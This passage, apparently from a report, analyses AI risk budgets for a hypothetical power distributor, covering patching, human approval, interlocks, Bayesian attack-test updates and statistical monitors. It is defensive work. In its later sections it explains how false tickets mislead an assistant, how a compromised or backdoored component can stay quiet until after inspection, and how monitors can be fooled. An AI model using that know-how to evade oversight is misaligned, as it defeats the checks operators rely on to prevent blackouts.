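A known flaw raises p until someone fixes it, but the fix can cause an outage. *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times, November 2026) describes a week of failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, the Federal Aviation Administration and other organisations. One failure took down a National Security Agency (NSA) network for classified communications. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, attributed the NSA outage to patches for flaws that AI had helped to find in PHP, a widely used programming language. Clayton said some systems did "not come back up" after patching.

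The NSA itself mentioned only routine maintenance and, according to Cyprus Mail's *NSA hit by outage as US tech disruptions mount* (2026), said its mission-critical capabilities kept working. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) notes that this was the only outage in the series that anyone had explicitly and publicly tied to AI. The evidence for a wider pattern is therefore weak, but the mechanism is plausible because AI can find flaws in many systems at once, and organisations then hurry to patch them all.

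Suppose the distributor learns of a flaw in the server software that runs both its assistant and its operators' screens. Each day without the patch adds 0.00001 to the chance of a blackout. An untested patch has a 0.0005 chance of causing one. A week of testing reduces that chance to 0.00005.

| Approach | Risk from attackers | Risk from the patch | Total | Total for four patches a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
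| Install at once | 0 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0020 |
| Test for a week | 0.00007 | 0.00005 | 0.00012 | **0.0005** |
| Wait 90 days for planned maintenance | 0.0009 | 0.00005 | 0.00095 | 0.0038 |

Installing four patches a year without testing them would add as much risk as the distributor allows for attacks on all its AI components combined. Waiting until planned maintenance to install them would add almost twice as much. Such delays are common in OT. Hollerer and colleagues describe a scoring system for flaws in robots that counts the years since each flaw became public, because OT owners tend to leave updates uninstalled for longer than IT owners do.

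The best delay depends on how fast attackers work. If the daily risk were more than about six times as high, the distributor should install the patch at once. The Associated Press cites a Google report that attackers use AI to analyze patches and find the flaws they fix, so the danger may rise on the day the patch comes out. The distributor could cut the server's outside connections during testing, which would lower the daily risk and give it more time to test.

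A test can also miss a fault that takes months to appear. Microsoft traced part of its outage to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer. The distributor should therefore keep the old version ready to restore and avoid patching the main and backup servers on the same day.

Retraining a model may correct a weakness, but it also produces a different component, and the evidence for the old version may no longer apply. CISA and ASD's ACSC tell operators to update and validate their models regularly, and warn that AI may not meet the strict safety standards that infrastructure requires. If testing and approving a new version takes six weeks, the distributor cannot retrain every month without skipping tests or running several approvals at once. It could instead put the safety function in a conventional interlock, so that engineers can certify the interlock once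 and retrain the model behind it more often.

### Human approval and narrow permissions

Thapa and colleagues use the term "bounded deployment" for an AI system whose owner limits its authority, connections and the harm it can do. The owner might give it access to only a few tools, keep a way to reverse its actions and require a person to approve the important ones. These limits reduce g whether or not the model is easy to fool.

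Human review also reduces the time that AI agents save. In California, agents go through 500 outage requests a night in under eight minutes. Reviewers who spent two minutes on each request would need almost 17 hours, which would remove most of the time saved. Reviewers who tried to keep up with the agents would have less than a second per request.

Experiments suggest that people often fail to catch bad advice. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students do a simulated flight task with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid recommended a wrong action, the students followed the advice about 65 percent of the time, even though reliable instruments in front of them contradicted it. When the aid did not flag a problem, they missed it 41 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for students who had no aid.

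Professionals do better, but not well enough to rely on. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists X-rays with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, about 80 percent of the radiologists' ratings were correct. When it was wrong, the least experienced radiologists rated only 20 percent of the X-rays correctly and the most experienced 46 percent.

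Neither experiment took place in a control room, and the errors did not come from an attacker, who would try to make bad advice look reasonable. Still, the results suggest that the distributor's own drill, in which operators approved 20 of 40 planted recommendations, was realistic. An attacker can also choose a stormy night, when operators are rushed and tired. If that raised the share of bad advice they approve from 50 to 80 percent, g would rise from 0.001 to 0.0016, the assistant's risk would rise from 0.0004 to 0.00064, and the distributor would exceed its budget.

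A second approver would help only if that person judged the recommendation without seeing the first approver's decision. Even then, both might consult the same false diagram. The distributor would probably gain more by reserving careful checks for the few actions that could black out a large area. If 5 of its 50 daily switching jobs carry that risk, operators could spend 20 minutes checking each of those 5 and finish in under two hours.

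Approval also keeps operators in practice for when they have to work without the AI, as CISA and ASD's ACSC point out, but g doesn't capture this benefit.

### When security gets in the way of safety

Some security measures can cause the harm they are supposed to prevent. At level 4 of IEC 62443, for example, operators need a second proof of identity even inside the control room. Suppose an operator has less than a minute to open a breaker before a fault spreads, and this happens once every two years. If the second identity check delays the operator too long one time in 50, and one such delay in ten causes a blackout, the check causes 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.001 blackouts a year. That is half the number the distributor allows from attacks on all three AI components combined. The check reduces blackouts overall only if it prevents more than 0.001 a year by stopping attacks.

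The distributor could avoid most of this conflict by keeping one console permanently logged in, inside a locked and staffed room. The door lock would partly replace the login. Operators could open breakers there immediately but would still need the second proof of identity to change settings or connect from outside.

Safety measures can weaken security too. Hollerer and colleagues give the example of an emergency stop that unlocks the exits, which lets an intruder walk in. The emergency stop has to stay, so the owner must protect whatever is behind those exits in another way. Hollerer and colleagues also warn that an attacker who tampers with a safety system may stop it from working when people need it.

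Protecting an AI component can delay urgent messages. A filter could protect the distributor's assistant by holding back any ticket with an instruction to depart from normal procedure. Many attacks would contain such an instruction, but so would a genuine message from a crew in an emergency. The filter should send these tickets straight to an operator instead of leaving them in a queue.

### Hardening, limiting or doing without

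CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to check whether an established tool would meet their needs before they choose AI. An operator that uses no AI avoids attacks on AI, but people or older software must still do the work, and they make mistakes too. Attackers can also mislead a human planner with a false ticket.

Suppose that planning by hand causes twice as many blackouts through ordinary mistakes as planning with the assistant. The new interlock stops nine tenths of the blackouts from attacks and half of those from ordinary mistakes, whoever wrote the plan. The expected numbers of blackouts in 10,000 years are then:

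| | From attacks | From ordinary mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant, no new interlock | 40 | 9 | 49 |
| By hand, no new interlock | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Assistant, new interlock | 4 | 4.5 | **8.5** |
| By hand, new interlock | 0.2 | 9 | 9.2 |

Without the new interlock, the distributor would be much safer planning by hand. With it, the two methods are about equally safe, and the inputs are too uncertain for the small difference between them to mean much. Someone who counted only attacks would find planning by hand 20 times as safe, with or without the interlock. It is also important to give both methods the same safeguards, because comparing an assistant that has the interlock with manual planning that lacks it would bias the result in favor of the AI.

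The distributor has three ways to bring the assistant's risk from attacks down from 0.004 to its share of 0.0004 or below:

| Option | What changes | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Harden the model | p falls from 0.10 to 0.01 | At least $299,000 for tests |
| Limit what its advice can do | g falls from 0.01 to 0.001 | $46,000 |
| Plan by hand | No assistant to attack | $110,000 for staff |

The first figure assumes the distributor has to show with 95 percent confidence that p is below 1 percent. That takes 299 attack campaigns with no successes, at perhaps $1,000 each, and the distributor would have to repeat them for every new version of the model. Engineers can test an interlock against a list of dangerous commands, and the result doesn't depend on how clever the attacker's text is. The staff cost assumes half an hour for each of the ten daily jobs that the present team couldn't plan without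 the assistant.

Limiting authority has a hidden cost if it makes the component less useful. If the limit costs C a year and destroys a share s of the component's yearly benefit V, it is cheaper than removing the component when:

**C + sV < V, or s < 1 − C/V**

With C = $46,000 and V = $110,000, the interlock is the better choice if it removes less than 58 percent of the assistant's benefit. An interlock that blocks only dangerous commands should remove very little of it.

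This works well for the assistant because its main use is preparing plans, which it can do without controlling the breakers. A model that adjusts voltage several times a second would be useless if it had to wait for approval. Its owner could instead restrict it to a narrow range of settings that engineers have shown to be safe. If no such range is wide enough to be useful, a conventional controller may be the better choice. The anomaly detector has almost no authority to take away, so the distributor has to improve its detection or protect the equipment behind it.

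The distributor could compare the load forecaster with an older statistical model and have staff check the data before buying power if the two forecasts differ by more than 100 megawatts. If the older model uses different data, an attacker could then shift the forecast only slightly without being noticed. Replacing the AI forecast with the older model would sacrifice much more accuracy. In Britain's solar project, the older model's average error was almost three times that of the best AI forecast, and errors of that size can also leave a grid short of power.

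## Checking that the target is still met in operation

The hypothetical distributor's plan meets its budget when managers approve it. But its figures for λ, p and g are based on particular versions of the components, a particular network and the attacks known at the time, all of which change. Banerjee and Raju argue that operators should treat risk as changing throughout a system's life, not as a fixed property established before launch.

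### What makes an estimate out of date

A new model version is the most obvious change, because nobody has attacked it yet. Suppliers also make changes that customers may not hear about, such as replacing the foundation model behind an assistant without renaming the product. Inside the company, technicians may start bypassing an interlock again, or operators may get used to approving whatever the assistant recommends.

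Ordinary drift can make a component easier to attack. Suppose a one-degree error in the temperature readings once shifted the distributor's load forecast by 20 megawatts, but now shifts it by 30 because more homes have electric heating. An attacker who wants to move the forecast by 100 megawatts then has to falsify the temperature by only 3.3 °C instead of 5 °C, and a plausibility check is less likely to catch the smaller error. The success probability p has therefore risen, even though the attackers are no more skilled.

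An operator can decide in advance which changes should trigger a new assessment:

| Change | Figures in doubt | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version or supplier's part | p | Attack tests on the complete product |
| Newly published attack | λ and p | Tests with that attack, forecast of attempts |
| Shift in demand, weather or equipment | p and g | Tests at different attack strengths, grid simulations |
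| New connection or data source | λ, p, g and the achieved security level (SL-A) | Analysis of zones and conduits |
| Changed interlock, procedure or staffing | g | Operator drills, list of dangerous commands |

It should also repeat the tests at fixed intervals, since nobody will notice every change.

### Updating the estimate of p

If 3 of 20 new attack tests succeed, the distributor can use Bayesian updating to combine this result with its earlier evidence about p. Setting p to 15 percent would discard that earlier evidence. Jackson and colleagues list capability benchmarks, red-team exercises (attack tests by a friendly team) and observed incidents as evidence for refining a risk estimate in this way.

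The beta distribution makes the arithmetic easy. It has two parameters, a and b, which behave like counts of past successes and failures, and its mean is a/(a + b). After s successful attacks and f failed ones:

**Beta(a, b) → Beta(a + s, b + f)**

Suppose a component like the load forecaster faces two serious attempts a year, with a g of 0.01 and a share of 0.001 blackouts a year. The analyst's belief about p is a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 19, which has a mean of 5 percent. The component is exactly on budget, because 2 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.001. After 20 tests, with 3 successes and 17 failures, the parameters are 4 and 36, and the mean is 10 percent. The component's expected blackouts rise to 0.002 a year, twice its share. If the distributor's other components stay as they were, their total rises from 0.002 to 0.003, which puts the whole plan over budget.

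The result could be due to chance. Even if p were 5 percent, about one in 13 series of 20 attacks would include 3 or more successes. The update already accounts for this, which is why the mean rises to 10 percent rather than to the observed 15 percent. Bringing the mean back to 5 percent would take another 40 tests without a successful attack.

The 95 percent upper bound rises less, from 14.6 to 18.7 percent, because the new tests also reduce the uncertainty. Under the stricter rule of comparing this bound with the budget, the component would have been over budget from the start.

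The updated mean depends on the weight of the old evidence as well as on the new results. Parameters of 10 and 190 also have a mean of 5 percent, but they represent 200 earlier tests instead of 20, and the same new results would raise the mean only to 5.9 percent. That is reasonable if the component hasn't changed. If the supplier has replaced the model, the 200 tests were of a different product, and the analyst should shrink both parameters before adding the new results. Halving the original 1 and 19 first, for example, would give a new mean of 11.7 percent. Deciding how far to shrink them requires judgement, and a team that wants to stay on budget has a reason to keep the old tests at full weight.

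Only attacks on the component itself can go into these counts. When a new AI model does well on a hacking benchmark, the distributor has a reason to run more tests, but it can't add the score to a or b.

### Monitors with a guaranteed false-alarm rate

Between tests, an operator can monitor how the component performs in daily use, but repeated checks will eventually produce a bad result by chance. If each monthly check has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in two years is 71 percent.

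Statisticians have found ways to limit the chance that a monitor ever raises a false alarm, however long it runs. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) notes that an alarm may trigger costly measures, and uses a method called testing by betting. A hypothetical gambler starts with $1 and keeps betting that the component's error rate is above its limit. If the rate stays within the limit, the bets are at best fair, so the gambler has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching $20. Raising the alarm at $20 therefore keeps the chance of a false alarm to at most 5 percent.

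A recent method of a related kind comes from Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. It raises an alarm when:

**L > U₀ + ε**

U₀ is a cautious high estimate of the error rate at approval, and ε is the increase the operator will tolerate. L is a cautious low estimate of the running risk, which is the average error rate since the component entered service. The method calculates L so that, with a stated probability, it stays below the true average at every step.

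Estimating the error rate requires knowing which outputs were wrong. For a load forecast this takes no extra work, because the actual load is known within hours. For the switching assistant, an engineer has to check each recommendation. Zhang and colleagues reduce this work by using a second model to classify most of the outputs and a few human checks to correct its bias. For example, if the second model classifies 1,500 recommendations, it might flag 4 percent as wrong. Engineers then check another 100 and find 7 wrong, while the second model flags 5 of the same 100. The corrected estimate is 4 + (7 − 5) = 6 percent.

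Zhang and colleagues tested the method on an image classifier and on a language model that answers exam questions. They gradually added noise to the images, and from step 200 they gave the language model harder questions. At each step, the monitor received one output with a true label and 15 without one.

| | Images | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Running risk passes the limit | Step 600 | Step 280 |
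| Alarm, new method | About 760 | About 500 |
| Alarm, true labels only | About 800 | About 530 |

With the second model, the alarm comes 30 or 40 steps earlier, but most of the delay remains. The distributor's assistant plans 50 switching jobs a day, enough for about three steps, so a delay of 220 steps would last more than ten weeks. These tests also allowed a 25 percent chance of a false alarm, and a stricter limit would delay the alarm further.

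A running average is also slow to show sudden changes. If a component makes errors 2 percent of the time for 1,000 steps and then 12 percent of the time, the average takes another 429 steps to pass 5 percent. Zhang and colleagues designed the method for lasting deterioration, so an operator who is worried about sudden changes needs a different monitor or has to restart the average from time to time. Each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

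Other monitors try to avoid the need for human checks. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) extends risk monitoring to models that keep changing after deployment, and replaces true labels with signals such as the model's uncertainty. In the image test by Zhang and colleagues, this approach raised no alarm during the period they studied.

An operator can also check each output as the model writes it. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) use a separate model to score the text at every stage and raise an alarm when the score first falls below a threshold set using labelled examples. The monitor caught nearly all harmful outputs in one data set with a scoring model trained for the task, but fewer than 80 percent in another with a general-purpose model. The operator can choose the threshold to guarantee a limit on either false alarms or missed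 harmful outputs. An attacker can do little to break the guarantee on false alarms, which concerns harmless outputs, but can break the one on misses by producing output unlike any of the labelled examples.

None of these monitors measures r. The distributor expects two attempts a year on its forecaster, and no statistical method can detect a change in p from two events. A rising rate of ordinary errors is a reason to repeat the attack tests, but the distributor can infer very little from a steady rate about how the component would respond to an attacker.

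### CENTRY

CENTRY, the framework that Banerjee and Raju propose, is an attempt to estimate risk continually and act on the estimate automatically. It defines risk as the expected amount of harm over a stated period and divides it among the data, the hardware and the model:

**R ≈ R(data) + R(hardware) + R(model)**

Each part has its own budget. Nobody can observe the three risks directly, so CENTRY treats them as hidden states that change slowly and infers them from behaviour. It sees only what the AI system receives and what it does in response, and repeats a cycle:

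1. It predicts the next interaction.
2. It compares the prediction with what happened. The measure of surprise is −ln(the probability it had given to the actual outcome).
3. It updates its beliefs about the hidden states and converts them into a rating between 0 and 1 for each part.
4. It compares the ratings with their limits, chooses an action if one is too high, and adjusts its own model and rules.

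The actions change how the system uses a part. If the data rating is too high, CENTRY might block an unreliable source. For hardware, it might limit computing time or memory. For the model, it might switch to a safer model, disable tools or require human approval.

The main theorem on budgets covers the true risks over the next T steps. It makes three assumptions. CENTRY's estimate of the chance that a part will exceed its budget at a given step must never be too low by more than a known margin. There must always be an available action that keeps each estimate, plus this margin, within an allowance for that part and step. And all these allowances must add up to no more than δ. Under these assumptions:

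**P(all three parts stay within budget for all T steps) ≥ 1 − δ**

The proof is simple, since the chance of at least one breach can't exceed the sum of the chances of each. Meeting the assumptions is harder. Suppose the distributor wants 95 percent confidence over 30 daily steps. With three parts there are 90 possible breaches, so an equal division allows each a probability of 0.05/90, or about 0.00056. The estimates must not be too low by more than that. To confirm such a small probability from experience, the distributor would need about 5,400 independent observations without a breach, and it can't observe the true risks. A second theorem shows that any excess over the limits eventually dies away, but it applies to CENTRY's ratings, not to the true risks, and it assumes that the excess shrinks on average by a fixed proportion at every step.

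Banerjee and Raju have not tested CENTRY experimentally. They illustrate it with an assistant that gives clinicians information about medicines. A clinician asks about taking two drugs together, and the assistant confidently replies, without citing a source, that no special monitoring is needed. CENTRY had predicted a 4 percent chance of such a reply, so the surprise is 3.2, above the threshold of 2.5. The data rating is 0.977, above its limit of 0.3, while the other two ratings are well below their limits of 0.2. CENTRY turns off a source of doubtful origin and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant may answer confidently. The predicted data rating then falls to 0.02.

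The example shows how the steps fit together and that CENTRY could respond to an odd reply without medical knowledge. It is not evidence that CENTRY would find the right cause, because Banerjee and Raju chose the numbers, including the beliefs that point to the data and the rule that makes the rating fall after the intervention. The example also does not establish whether the assistant's reply was wrong.

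Even a working version might identify the wrong part as the cause. Banerjee and Raju call the three-way split "operational" and say it is not a claim about causes. Suppose a false sentence in a maintenance ticket misleads the distributor's assistant. The data was false, but a better model might have ignored it. Blocking the source of the ticket would stop the bad advice, and replacing the model might too, so an improvement after either action wouldn't prove which part was at fault. The split can still help an operator decide what to try first, but using it to decide which supplier should pay, or to relax the protection of a part with a low rating, would be risky.

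The three parts also leave out the operator, the interlock and the relay, which determine most of g. Banerjee and Raju say that users could add further parts for human oversight and the place of deployment. Without such additions, the distributor could use CENTRY to look for changes in the assistant, but not to check that blackouts stay within a limit.

### An attacker who waits

All of these monitors depend on a visible change in behaviour. An attacker who has compromised a component can wait to use it until a cold evening when reserves are low. Until then, its outputs would be the same as without the attack, so CENTRY would detect nothing unusual and the error rate would stay normal.

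Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proves a version of this for one-time approval. Suppose an inspector approves sound systems with probability of at least 1 − γ and then stops checking for H tasks. If harmful events happen at a rate c normally and v under attack, an attacker who waits for the approval can cause at least this many extra events on average:

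**H × (v − c) × (1 − γ)**

With 1,000 unchecked tasks, v = 0.5, c = 0 and γ = 0.05, the result is 475. A more demanding test reduces this number only if it also rejects more systems that are sound. Singh tested an AI agent on simulated banking tasks after it had passed inspection, comparing runs with and without attacks. Security violations occurred in 96 of the 192 tasks with attacks and in none of the 191 without.

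Continued monitoring helps if the operator stops the component for good at the first alarm. Singh shows that the possible extra harm then grows roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, so a hundred times as many tasks allow only about ten times as much extra harm. In a live test, monitoring cut violations from 12 to 3.81 per 24 tasks, even though the attacker knew the monitor's rule and could see its current reading. There were no false alarms in 48 runs without attacks. However, the agent carried out only about half of its tasks on average, and part of the improvement came simply from stopping early.

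Those 3.81 violations could still cause a blackout. If each violation had a 0.001 chance of causing one, as with the distributor's assistant behind its new interlock, monitoring would cut the risk from such an attack from 0.012 to 0.0038. If the component controlled a breaker directly and g were close to one, the first violation would probably cause the blackout, and the alarm would come too late. Monitoring therefore works best where other safeguards already make a single bad output unlikely to cause a blackout.

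Regular red-team tests are a partial answer, because the testers don't have to wait for a real attack. Their value depends on their frequency. Suppose a newly published attack raises the forecaster's p from 0.05 to 0.5, and its risk to 0.01 blackouts a year. With tests every 90 days, the change goes unnoticed for 45 days on average and adds about 0.0011 expected blackouts, more than the forecaster's share for the whole year. With monthly tests, it adds about 0.0004. But such tests will probably miss a backdoor.

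Checks on provenance, the record of where each part came from, don't depend on the model's behaviour. The distributor can calculate a digital fingerprint of the model file it tested and compare it every day with the fingerprint of the file in use. It can also require a signature for each update and keep a record of who supplied each batch of training data. These checks reveal that someone has replaced a file, even if the new file behaves perfectly. They fail if the attacker corrupted the model before the supplier signed it, or if the backdoor was already in the version the distributor tested.

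If engineers spot-check the assistant's recommendations at random, an attacker can't be sure that inspection is over. Reworking a tenth of them from scratch gives a 10 percent chance of catching any given false one and a 65 percent chance of catching at least one of ten. Engineers should rework every recommendation that could black out a large area. Singh's monitor also depends on trustworthy records of what happened, so the distributor should keep them where an attacker who controls the component can't alter them.

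### When a budget is exceeded

Under official rules and guidance, monitoring should lead to action. Singh notes that NIST's framework for AI risk covers incident response and decommissioning after deployment, and that Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to set up a monitoring system. Neither gives a limit at which an operator must switch a component off, so the distributor has to set its own.

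How fast it must act depends on how far the component is over budget. A useful figure is the number of days in which the present risk would use up a whole year's share:

**days = 365 × share / present r**

The forecaster whose mean p rose to 10 percent has a share of 0.001 and a risk of 0.002 a year, so it would use up its share for the year in about 182 days. That gives the distributor time to run more tests and plan a repair. The distributor would have much less time if the supplier replaced the assistant's model without notice and technicians were also found to have bypassed the new interlock. Until the distributor has tested the new model, it should assume that every attempt succeeds. With four attempts a year and a g of 0.01, the assistant's risk is 0.04 a year against a share of 0.0004, so it would use up its share for the year in under four days. Staff should restrict the assistant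 the same day and investigate afterwards.

The first response to an alarm should be quick, and easy to reverse in case the alarm is false. Schirmer and colleagues suggest stopping the output, passing it to a stronger checker or asking a person to review it. The distributor can go back to planning by hand instead of using the assistant, and staff can check every forecast from the forecaster against the older statistical model. The anomaly detector has no such fallback, so the distributor should leave it running, cut outside connections to the control network and require a second person to confirm dangerous commands.

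Restarting a component needs stricter rules than stopping it. Singh's limit on harm holds only if the stop is permanent. If an operator restarts the component after every alarm, a patient attacker can cause harm up to that limit again each time. Before a restart, the distributor should therefore find the cause or replace the component with a copy it trusts, and then repeat enough attack tests to show that the component's risk is back within its share. Someone on every shift needs the authority to stop a component without asking, but a restart should need approval from someone who doesn't depend on the component to meet a deadline.

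If no repair lowers a component's risk enough, the distributor can give it some of another component's unused share of the allowed risk, or withdraw it. The distributor can also ask whoever set the limit to reconsider it. Managers shouldn't lower the risk estimate by assuming fewer attacks unless they have new evidence about the attackers.
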